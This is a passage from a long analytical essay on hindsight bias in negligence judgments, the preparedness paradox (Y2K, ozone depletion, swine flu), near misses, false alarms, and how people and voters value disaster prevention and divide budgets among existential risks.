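Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges, with an average age of 31, the same criminal case but told only half of them how it ended. The judges who knew the ending found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to call the defendant negligent. The increase in how foreseeable the harm seemed accounted for the effect on their verdicts. This is good evidence that legal training doesn't remove the bias, but the experiment didn't compare judges with lay people, so it can't show whether training reduces it.

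Strohmaier and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 1,729 insolvency lawyers, accountants and other professionals, only 73 of whom said they were judges. Participants read about a chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. In the first experiment, learning that the company had gone bankrupt raised the average estimated chance of bankruptcy only from 48 to 52 percent, but it lowered ratings of the plan by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. In the second, the estimated chance rose from 34 to 42 percent, and ratings of the plan again fell.

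The results for legal responsibility were less consistent. Bankruptcy made the executive seem more responsible in the first experiment but not in the second. In the second experiment, people who didn't know the outcome had to read the bankruptcy ending as a hypothetical before they answered. Picturing the bankruptcy may have made them judge the executive about as harshly as people who thought it had happened.

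### Why hindsight alone does not make prevention look overpriced

In the negligence experiments, people who knew about a disaster wanted more precaution than people who didn't. In Hand's terms, hindsight raises people's estimate of P, which makes the same B easier to justify. Three quarters of the students at the Duluth hearing thought the operator was not worth $100,000 a year, while most of the jurors thought the city should have paid it. Hindsight bias by itself therefore makes prevention look like better value, so Yudkowsky's argument needs a further assumption.

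Fear of being sued has a similar effect. Kamin and Rachlinski expected people who might face such verdicts to spend more on safety than its benefits justify. In the theoretical model in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025), auditors who foresee the judges' bias are likely to take excessive care. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and found that they penalised companies for having weighed the cost of safety against the reduction in risk. Objecting to that weighing is different from underestimating the cost. Fear of being sued affects only people who expect to be judged afterwards, and there would be no courts after human extinction.

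The missing assumption is Yudkowsky's second premise, which concerns B and says that people picture only the precaution that would have stopped this particular accident. In the Duluth story, a city memo in the evidence listed car accidents, boat collisions and flooding among the hazards of the new bridge. Suppose each of these three hazards had a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 million loss, and each required a separate precaution costing $100,000 a year. Beforehand, the city would have had to spend $300,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $150,000, so the precautions would not have been worth the money. After the flood, an onlooker who thinks only of the operator sees that spending $100,000 would have prevented a $1 million loss. He may then consider a $300,000 safety budget excessive, since one operator would have been enough.

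Even then, prevention may not look overpriced. Suppose the flood also leads the onlooker to put the chance of every hazard at 13 percent, the average that the Duluth jurors gave for the flood. The expected loss is then $390,000, and the full $300,000 programme looks worthwhile. Prevention looks overpriced only if the onlooker's sense of danger rises mainly for the hazard that caused the accident.

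One result from the German judges fits this condition. Judges who knew the outcome rated the specific harm that occurred as more foreseeable than the other judges did, but they did not give significantly higher ratings when asked whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan warn that the two groups may have understood the general question differently, since judges who knew the outcome probably had it in mind when they answered.

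None of these experiments directly measures whether people count only the cost of the one precaution that would have prevented the disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski told everyone the cost of a single precaution, and the farmer in Kneer and Skoczen's story had only one danger to guard against. A direct test could give participants a list of equally serious warnings with the cost of resolving each, and tell only some participants which warning came true. It would then ask everyone what preventing the disaster would have cost. A lower figure from the participants who knew the outcome would support the premise. Without such a result, the premise rests on anecdotes like the box-cutter ban.

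### What reduces the effect

Warnings seem to help little. In the drawbridge trial, the judge reminded the third group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. They still found the city liable almost as often as the second group did. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of 20 percentage points. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which warnings, appeals to try harder and rewards for unbiased answers all failed.

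Some evidence suggests that people can correct themselves when asked for a separate foresight judgment. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 58.9 percent. When they were then asked for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49.2 percent, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias.

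Kneer and Skoczen tested three other remedies on the farmer story. The table gives the difference (d) between readers of the flood ending and readers of the harmless one. "ns" marks differences that were not statistically significant. The test in which people saw both endings had its own comparison sample.

| Judgment | No remedy | Own estimate first | Expert says 5% | No remedy (second sample) | Both endings shown |
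|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 (ns) | 0.55 | 0.29 (ns) |
| Chance as the farmer could see it | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 (ns) | 0.83 | 0.22 (ns) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 (ns) | 0.60 | 0.12 (ns) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

Making a forecast was the least effective of the three methods. People who estimated the chance of a flood before learning the ending still changed their estimates afterwards, and the small reductions in the table could be due to chance. The method did somewhat better in a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, where knowing the outcome no longer had a significant effect on judgments of probability or negligence. A written forecast may be more useful to other people, as a record of what someone believed before the event, even if that person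 later remembers it differently.

Considering the outcome that did not occur worked better. Kneer and Skoczen showed people both endings and told them which one had happened. This clearly reduced the effect of knowing the outcome on judgments of negligence and of how likely a flood was from the farmer's point of view, but the reduction for the overall probability of a flood could be due to chance. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier studies reduced the effect by having people give reasons why events might have gone differently or list facts in favour of other outcomes. Their own jurors only had to imagine alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed.

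Oeberst and Goeckenjan also counted considering the opposite outcome among the most effective measures against hindsight bias. They thought the bias came from the effort to explain what happened, so thinking harder wouldn't help unless people thought specifically about how the same facts could have led to something else. But they knew of no test with judges in criminal negligence cases, and they questioned whether courts could get judges to do it systematically. They asked whether keeping the outcome from judges would be easier, but thought this seemed impossible in Germany, partly because a negligence offence there requires that the defendant caused harm. They suggested that expert witnesses could sometimes work from only the information the defendant had at the time.

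Stating the probability was the most reliable remedy. When an expert witness testified that the chance of a flood had been 5 percent, the two groups no longer differed significantly in their judgments of probability or negligence. Hedden and Dorst would expect this, because the testimony leaves little doubt about what the evidence supported. Some of the effect on blame and punishment remained, as expected if outcome bias is a separate process. Kneer and Skoczen caution that courts would have to choose such experts with great care, because one person's figure can strongly sway a verdict. The method also requires experts to estimate the probability with some confidence, which is much harder for an unprecedented disaster than for a river with sixty years of records.

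## Why does prevention look unnecessary when no disaster follows?

In the negligence experiments, people knew about a disaster and looked for what would have prevented it. When precautions come first and no disaster follows, there is no fatal mistake to find, and the precautions start to look foolish. This is called the preparedness paradox. *The Prophet's Paradox*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a version in which the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit the person who gave it gets later. People who blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg would hardly have thanked him for steering around it.

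### What a quiet outcome can show

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst in the next big flood, and the town pays to strengthen it. The flood comes and the dam holds. If the repair was certain to work, the dam would have held whether or not it needed strengthening. A resident who gave even odds before the flood that the repair was needed should therefore still give even odds. The dam's survival is no evidence that the money was wasted or that the engineer was right.

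If the repair might have failed, the dam's survival in the flood is some evidence that the old dam was sound. Suppose she gave a weak dam only a 50 percent chance of holding after the repair. A sound dam would certainly hold, so by Bayes' rule her confidence that the old dam was weak should fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent. If she had given the repair a 90 percent chance, her confidence should fall only to about 47 percent. It is therefore reasonable for people to believe somewhat less in the danger when no disaster follows, and the drop should be largest among those who expected trouble despite the precautions.

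Neglect can look successful for the same reason. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes a hypothetical civilization that deflects incoming asteroids and another that ignores them. Until an asteroid hits the second, neither sees an impact, and both conclude that their strategy works.

We need other evidence to tell the two explanations apart. The most direct is what happened in a similar town that didn't repair its dam. The builders may also have found rotten concrete, or an engineering model that predicts other dams well may show what the flood would have done to this one. Leaks in an unrepaired section would show on a small scale what might have happened without the repairs. All of this evidence can mislead, though. The other town may have had a smaller flood, and the faults in this dam may not have been dangerous.

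### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 (Y2K) for 1900 and make errors when sorting dates or checking whether something had expired. By the late 1990s, people feared that power, banking and transport systems would fail together on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent years on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

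*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the Y2K bug at about $100 billion. Martyn Thomas, who had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, estimated in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the world spent $300 billion to $500 billion, but he warned that the evidence for this figure was poor. The bug's true cost was lower than total spending because some of the money bought equipment that organizations would have replaced a few years later anyway.

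Some of the faults were real and serious. When a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About a tenth of Visa's card terminals couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999. Thomas had an interest in defending the work, but a failed test is good evidence whoever reports it. A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, that the tills and much of the supply chain would have stopped, but his claim is weaker evidence because he had no such test to support it.

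A few faults still occurred. A program in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which is evidence against the precautions.

The comparison with less prepared countries is harder to interpret. In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, but none of these countries had a serious breakdown. The Australian economist John Quiggin, one of the few public sceptics before 2000, made the lack of serious failures in less prepared countries a main part of his case in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004). Italy's official Y2K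 body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare. Quiggin argued that if the standard account had been right, countries that relied on old computers and code should have suffered most.

Defenders of the spending replied that these countries had done more than it seemed. Goodwin reported that the £1.6 million critics cited as the Italian government's total spending only paid for running the coordinating office. Thomas cites estimates that Americans spent $34 billion on the problem in 1999, Italians $2.5 billion and Venezuelans $100 million. Dividing these sums by the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology a country had, gives about $195, $97 and $38 per line. Italy therefore spent about half as much per line as the United States, which makes it a poor example of a country that did nothing.

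Russia is a better example, since Goodwin accepted that it had spent far less than Britain. But many Russian organizations had switched to manual methods or turned their clocks back, which only postponed the repair. Latecomers everywhere also benefited from tools that others had paid to develop. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and analysts expected this to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools eventually brought it down to a few cents. Quiggin replied that Australia could have waited for the tools as well. But not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay to develop them.

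The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad had surprised it. A quiet outcome is informative in this situation, because anyone who had predicted breakdowns in countries with too few repairs had good reason afterwards to think that the bug was less dangerous, or much easier to fix, than they had believed.

#### Could anyone have known beforehand?

Some of the evidence for a smaller danger came before 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, the Senate committee heard that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines, would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged the spending justified, because the early evidence had made the danger look too serious to spend less. That reasoning supports the decisions made in 1998, but does not necessarily justify money spent in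 late 1999.

Quiggin thought the warning signs of overspending were clear by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, partly because many organizations' 2000 financial year began then. No critical system had failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. That inference is slightly too strong, because if such failures occurred independently, a year with three expected would still have none about one time in twenty. By Gartner's proportions, three expected failures in 1999 would imply five or six more later, so the quiet year ruled out a general collapse but not a handful of bad failures.

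In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), dated three weeks before the deadline, the Cambridge computer security researcher Ross Anderson assessed the risk before the outcome was known. In July 1998 he had told colleagues there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption and a 20 percent chance of no measurable damage to the economy. The university, which had some 7,000 staff and more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges, then surveyed its systems. Anderson found no bug that would have seriously harmed its operations, even if everyone had ignored it until January. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour.

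Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who did nothing was behaving rationally. This is unusually good evidence that a precaution was excessive, because he reached his view without knowing the outcome. The evidence is limited, though, because Cambridge benefited from work done elsewhere when manufacturers supplied patches for its expensive scientific equipment. Also, a laboratory that writes 200 to 300 cheques a month can go back to paper, but a large bank can't. Anderson still thought that a big company might collapse.

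Quiggin's alternative was to "fix on failure", which meant repairing most systems only when they broke and checking only the critical ones in advance. The record supports something close to this for small firms and most embedded chips, but it supports thorough checks for reactors, payment systems and large retailers. Robin Guenier, writing in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), put the average cost for Britain's 100 largest businesses at £20 million a year, a small share of their computing budgets and probably a reasonable price for staying open.

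It is unknown how much of the total Y2K spending was wasted, because nobody seriously tried to find out. Australia's official account of its programme, estimated at A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had studied the question since the Senate committee. Quiggin explained both the spending and the lack of evaluation by arguing that a manager who proposed waiting risked blame or a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who paid for every repair could credit the repairs if nothing broke.

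### Ozone depletion

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the treaty to phase them out. A Marginal Revolution post describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as an example of a predicted disaster that never came.

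Comparing countries that restricted CFCs with countries that didn't can't show what the Montreal Protocol prevented, because CFCs released anywhere spread through the whole atmosphere. But the damage had begun before the treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, and in 1987 research aircraft found high levels of reactive chlorine where the ozone was disappearing. The claim that there was never any danger can't account for this hole.

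Models can estimate the harm that prevention avoided. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world in which CFC production grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled in northern summers by 2060. In the real world, ozone outside the polar regions has stayed within a few percent of its earlier level. *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (van Dijk et al., 2013) estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year.

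The chemistry in these models is well tested, but the 3 percent growth is an assumption about what industry would have done. Without a treaty, some countries and companies would probably have cut back once they knew about the ozone hole, so the treaty itself may have prevented less harm than the models estimate. That affects how much credit the treaty deserves, but the danger was real, and ozone is the clearest of these cases of successful prevention.

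### Swine flu in 2009 and 1976

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu. Governments ordered huge amounts of vaccine, and most people who caught the virus recovered easily. A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Other critics pointed out that some of the WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies.

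One reply was that the pandemic had been worse than it looked. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation* (Dawood et al., 2012) put the total at about 284,500, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400. That is similar to the toll of an ordinary influenza year, except that about 80 percent of the dead were under 65.

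The evidence is poor for another possible reply, the preparedness paradox itself, which holds that the pandemic was mild because governments acted. *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010* (Borse et al., 2013) estimated that vaccination prevented 200 to 500 American deaths. About 12,500 Americans died, so the vaccine reduced deaths by at most about 4 percent. Australia and New Zealand had their winter before any vaccine was ready, and the virus was milder than planners had feared there too. Antiviral drugs and school closures may have helped somewhat, but the death toll was low mainly because the virus was mild.

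The best defence of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic is that governments had to order vaccine before anyone knew the disease would be mild. Early reports from Mexico suggested it was deadlier, and vaccine takes months to make. British planners worked with a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. An official review by Deirdre Hine in 2010 put the cost of the British response at about £1.2 billion and judged it proportionate. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. The order looks excessive in hindsight, but France had expected everyone to need two doses, and trials that autumn showed that one was enough for most adults. A committee that reviewed the WHO's conduct in 2011 found no sign of commercial influence on its decisions, but criticized it for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret.

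An earlier swine flu scare is easier to judge. In early 1976, a related virus infected around 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped in December. The virus never spread beyond the base. Most other countries had no mass vaccination and no epidemic either, so the vaccine was not what prevented one in the US. It also caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

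Hindsight makes it easy to condemn this programme too, but a less harmful precaution was available at the time. At least one government adviser had raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else. That would have kept most of the protection against an epidemic and avoided most of the harm if no epidemic came.

### Near misses

These cases show how to work out whether a precaution was needed, but they are less useful for showing how often people get the answer wrong. As a claim about psychology, the preparedness paradox is still supported mostly by anecdotes like the one about the ozone critic. The evidence that the public misread Y2K, for instance, consists of findings like a 2000 survey, cited by Quiggin, in which 63 percent of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers called it mostly hype. Nobody asked the same people before the date,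 and given the evidence on small firms and embedded chips, those who called it hype may have been partly right.

Researchers have run experiments on a similar case, the near miss, in which luck rather than precautions prevents a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. This is outcome bias again, since luck made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

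Dillon and Tinsley next tested whether near misses make people take more risks themselves. All participants saw the same data on how often failures occurred, but one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The researchers think the near misses lowered the risk people felt without changing the risk they calculated.

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more precautions if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur.

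AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses and points out that they are often two views of the same event. If a lorry skids and stops a metre from a school wall, one witness may think the brakes worked well, while another may think the lorry nearly hit the school. According to AIHA, the first reaction is much more common.

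Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a family thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of flooding their house. Their estimate for the next storm is 30 percent. If three storms then pass without a flood, by Bayes' rule they should be about 85 percent confident in the lower figure, and their estimate should fall to about 16 percent. As with the rocket launch, the outcome should do little to change the estimate of people who already know the odds. Dillon and Tinsley's participants were closer to that position because they had the failure data. A near miss that reveals a new weakness, such as water seeping under the door, should raise the estimate even though the house didn't flood.

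Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that organizations can overlook near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study by the business professor Peter Madsen, who examined anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA staff were less likely to report near misses in periods when the agency put less emphasis on safety. An organization may therefore record fewer near misses as it becomes more dangerous, and mistake the decline for an improvement in safety. The earlier Shuttle flights that returned with damaged O-rings are well-known near misses.

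### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm is a warning of a disaster that doesn't come, whether or not anybody acts on the warning. If people respond by ignoring the next warning, each unnecessary precaution does further harm. Tornadoes are a good test of whether this happens, because about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place.

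Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected and injured 14 to 32 percent more. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, but this is the strongest sign that false alarms lead to more deaths.

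A study of hurricanes had a different result. In 1996, officials in South Carolina ordered evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which both came ashore in North Carolina. For *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents afterwards and found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the second storm. People can watch a hurricane forecast change over days and see why officials ordered an evacuation, whereas a tornado siren gives them only minutes of warning and no explanation.

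An experiment supports the idea that the explanation matters. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people used overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made them somewhat less willing to follow the advice, but reducing false alarms helped only a little. People made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. Someone told that the chance of freezing is 30 percent expects most such nights to pass without ice, and has less reason to feel misled when they do.

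## Do people misjudge the price of prevention and the value of human survival?

Participants in the negligence experiments knew what each precaution cost, so those experiments couldn't show whether people misjudge the price of prevention. In *Preferences for Prevention*, Andrews and Ryan (2022) hid the price and found that people expect expensive problems to have expensive solutions. They call this mistake cost conflation.

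### Guessing the price from the damage

In an experiment reported in *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024), university students played in groups of four, each starting with 40 tokens worth 10 cents apiece. A group could prevent a simulated disaster by paying in enough tokens to reach a threshold. If it fell short, every player paid a penalty. A computer drew the penalty at random, between 1 and 30 tokens, and announced it. It drew the threshold separately and kept it secret, although the players knew that the group could afford it and that no single player could. The instructions made clear that the penalty and the threshold were unrelated.

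The players first guessed the threshold, with a 5-token bonus for a correct answer, and then each decided how much to pay in. When the penalty was larger, they guessed a higher threshold and also paid more. Some increase makes sense, because avoiding a larger loss is worth more, but the players paid more than the amount that would have maximised their earnings.

According to Andrews and Ryan, this leads groups to fail to prevent small disasters and to pay too much to prevent large ones that have a cheap solution. Suppose the threshold is 60 tokens, or 15 per player. If the penalty is 16 tokens, prevention is barely worth the money, but players who expect a small disaster to be cheap to stop might pay only 12 each and fall short. If the penalty is 30 tokens, they might pay 25 each and waste 10.

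Outside the laboratory, it can be sensible to guess the price of prevention from the damage, especially for someone who knows nothing else about the danger. A bigger flood, for example, usually needs a higher wall. The guess can still be badly wrong, since a cheap smoke alarm can save an expensive house. The students had no reason to guess this way, because the instructions had ruled out any connection between price and damage.

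Andrews and Ryan also report evidence that emphasizing the damage too much makes prevention less successful, because people come to see the problem as too big to solve. This seems to conflict with the game, in which players paid more when the penalties were larger. The results may differ because the players knew their group could afford the threshold, whereas nobody can promise the public that it can afford to prevent a global catastrophe. If so, campaigners who stress how terrible extinction would be should also explain what people can do about it, as Andrews and colleagues recommend for climate change.

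Cost conflation, if anything, counts against the second premise of the Challenger argument, that people looking back on a disaster picture one cheap fix. The loss of a space shuttle was enormous, so preventing it should have seemed expensive. But the students saw only the size of the damage, whereas anyone who has read about Challenger also knows about the O-rings. Perhaps people stop guessing the cost of prevention from the damage once they learn the cause, and judge it from the cause instead. The game can't test this because the students never learned a cause.

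### What voters reward and what they want

Governments spend far more on repairing damage than on preventing it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. They compared this spending with the results of five presidential elections in about 3,100 counties. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

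This would be a costly mistake by voters if Healy and Malhotra are right in their estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. The estimate comes from a statistical comparison of counties over time, in which a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with a 0.105 percent fall in damage in the next one. Spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle. An extra $6.7 million of spending therefore went with about $49.4 million less damage, which is $7.37 of damage prevented per extra dollar in a single cycle.

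Flood defences last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings in later cycles. They assumed that the defences lose 6 percent of their value each year and that the money could have earned 4 percent elsewhere. Each cycle's saving is then worth about two thirds of the one before, and the total is

$5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 + … ≈ $15.

The $15 estimate is very uncertain. With the standard error that Healy and Malhotra report for the 0.105 percent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from about $3 to $27. They also point out that $15 is an average. If the government had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next one would save less. The estimate covers floods, storms and other familiar hazards, for which engineers know roughly what a dollar buys, so it can't tell us the return on preventing human extinction.

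The election results are also weaker evidence of short-sightedness than they appear. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris, so voters may have been rewarding money they received, whatever it was for. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals was too imprecise to show whether voters would reward that too. Voters may also never hear about a new flood wall or, as in the preparedness paradox, may be unable to tell what it prevented.

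People who have suffered more from disasters don't seem much more willing to fund preparation for them, so ignorance of the danger may not be the problem. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. People whose households had suffered most from disasters in the past ten years gave preparedness less than $1 million more than people who had suffered least, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Official records of damage and injuries where people lived didn't predict their answers either. Patience predicted them slightly better, with the most patient people giving preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient.

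Information had a larger effect than experience. Bechtel and Mannino told some participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those participants gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million given by people who read no such message. The message relied on hindsight, because it counted the cost of preparing for a hurricane that everybody knows happened and left out the cost of protecting every other city that might have been hit. If the Challenger argument is right, people who see a cheap fix in hindsight should lose interest in broad preparation. These participants showed no sign of that, but the message recommended preparation in general rather than one particular fix.

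Participants in the same survey also considered a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage. Their support depended on whether it cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, but even at $2 million, more than 30 percent were opposed or undecided. Some may have objected to dams for reasons other than cost, and the most committed environmentalists were no more supportive of this one than people who cared little about the environment.

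Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the idea that the public undervalues prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain this preference, because a second survey of 2,104 people in 2023 produced similar results.

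To test whether these opinions would affect votes, Gilens and colleagues described a state governor running for re-election. The governor had either raised disaster spending, funded by higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, or declined to do so. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

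These are survey answers, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 disaster preparedness proposals that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all proposals that legislatures put to them. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put preparedness below the average, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster. The results at least show that voters will sometimes approve hundreds of millions of dollars for flood control.

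These findings can be reconciled with the election results, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted after spending they may not have known about, while Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what the governor had done. Bechtel and Mannino's survey is also consistent with these findings. They treated a median of 48 percent for preparedness as a sign of reluctance, but Gilens and colleagues note that this is a far higher share than the government spends.

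However, the survey questions make prevention sound better than it often is. Gilens and colleagues defined it as spending in advance "to prevent a future disaster". This wording implies that the disaster is coming and that the spending will work. A voter who likes prevention described this way might still refuse to pay for protection against something that will probably never happen.

Some of the underspending may come from politicians who misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Andrews and colleagues found a similar mistake in another of their games. Four players, the citizens, had to pay in enough to stop a disaster, while a fifth, the policymaker, could try a free technology that might stop it without their help. The technology could do no harm, so the policymaker's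 best choice was always to use it, unless hearing about it would make the citizens stop paying. When the technology had a 90 percent chance of working, 99 percent of policymakers used it, but only 39 percent did when the chance was 10 percent. Yet the citizens paid just as much whether the policymaker used it or not.

### Dividing money between threats to survival

Losses from floods and hurricanes add up, so preventing $1 million of flood damage is worth about the same whether or not a hurricane also strikes. Extinction is different, because humanity must survive every existential risk to avoid it. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each.

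Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget under this rule and then tested whether people divide it that way. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving risk A and a 60 percent chance of surviving risk B. Spending an entire $100 million budget on A would raise the chance of surviving A by 20 percentage points, while spending it all on B would raise the chance of surviving B by 30 points. Smaller sums bring proportionally smaller gains.

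| Spending | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| All on B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Half on each | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| All on A | 30% | 60% | 18% |

All the money should go to A, even though it buys more percentage points on B. Adding one point to a 10 percent chance raises the overall chance of survival by a tenth, while adding one point to a 60 percent chance raises it by only a sixtieth. The table also shows that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the others. Raising the chance of surviving B by 30 points adds only 3 points to the overall chance of survival, because A will probably kill everyone anyway.

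The best division depends on a ratio that Elga and colleagues call complacency, which is the present chance of surviving a risk divided by the amount the whole budget would add to it. The lower the ratio, the more money the risk deserves. With two risks, the share of the budget that should go to A is

1/2 + (complacency of B − complacency of A) / 2,

with anything above 1 counting as the whole budget and anything below 0 as none of it. In the example, A's complacency is 10/20 = 0.5 and B's is 60/30 = 2. The formula gives 1.25, so A gets everything. If the chance of surviving A had started at 30 percent, its complacency would have been 1.5 and the formula would have given 0.75. Spending $75 million on A and $25 million on B would then raise the chance of surviving both from 18 percent to about 30.4 percent.

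In the experiments, American adults recruited online played the director of an organisation that works on existential risks. Each person was given six problems drawn from a set of 120, and in each problem divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Elga and colleagues analysed data from 2,072 people after excluding those who failed an attention check.

Participants spread the money too evenly. On a scale where spending everything on one risk scores 0 and an equal three-way split scores about 1.10, the best answers averaged 0.83 and the participants' answers averaged 1.03. Some of the difference may come from averaging, since two people who each back a different risk look like an even split when their answers are combined.

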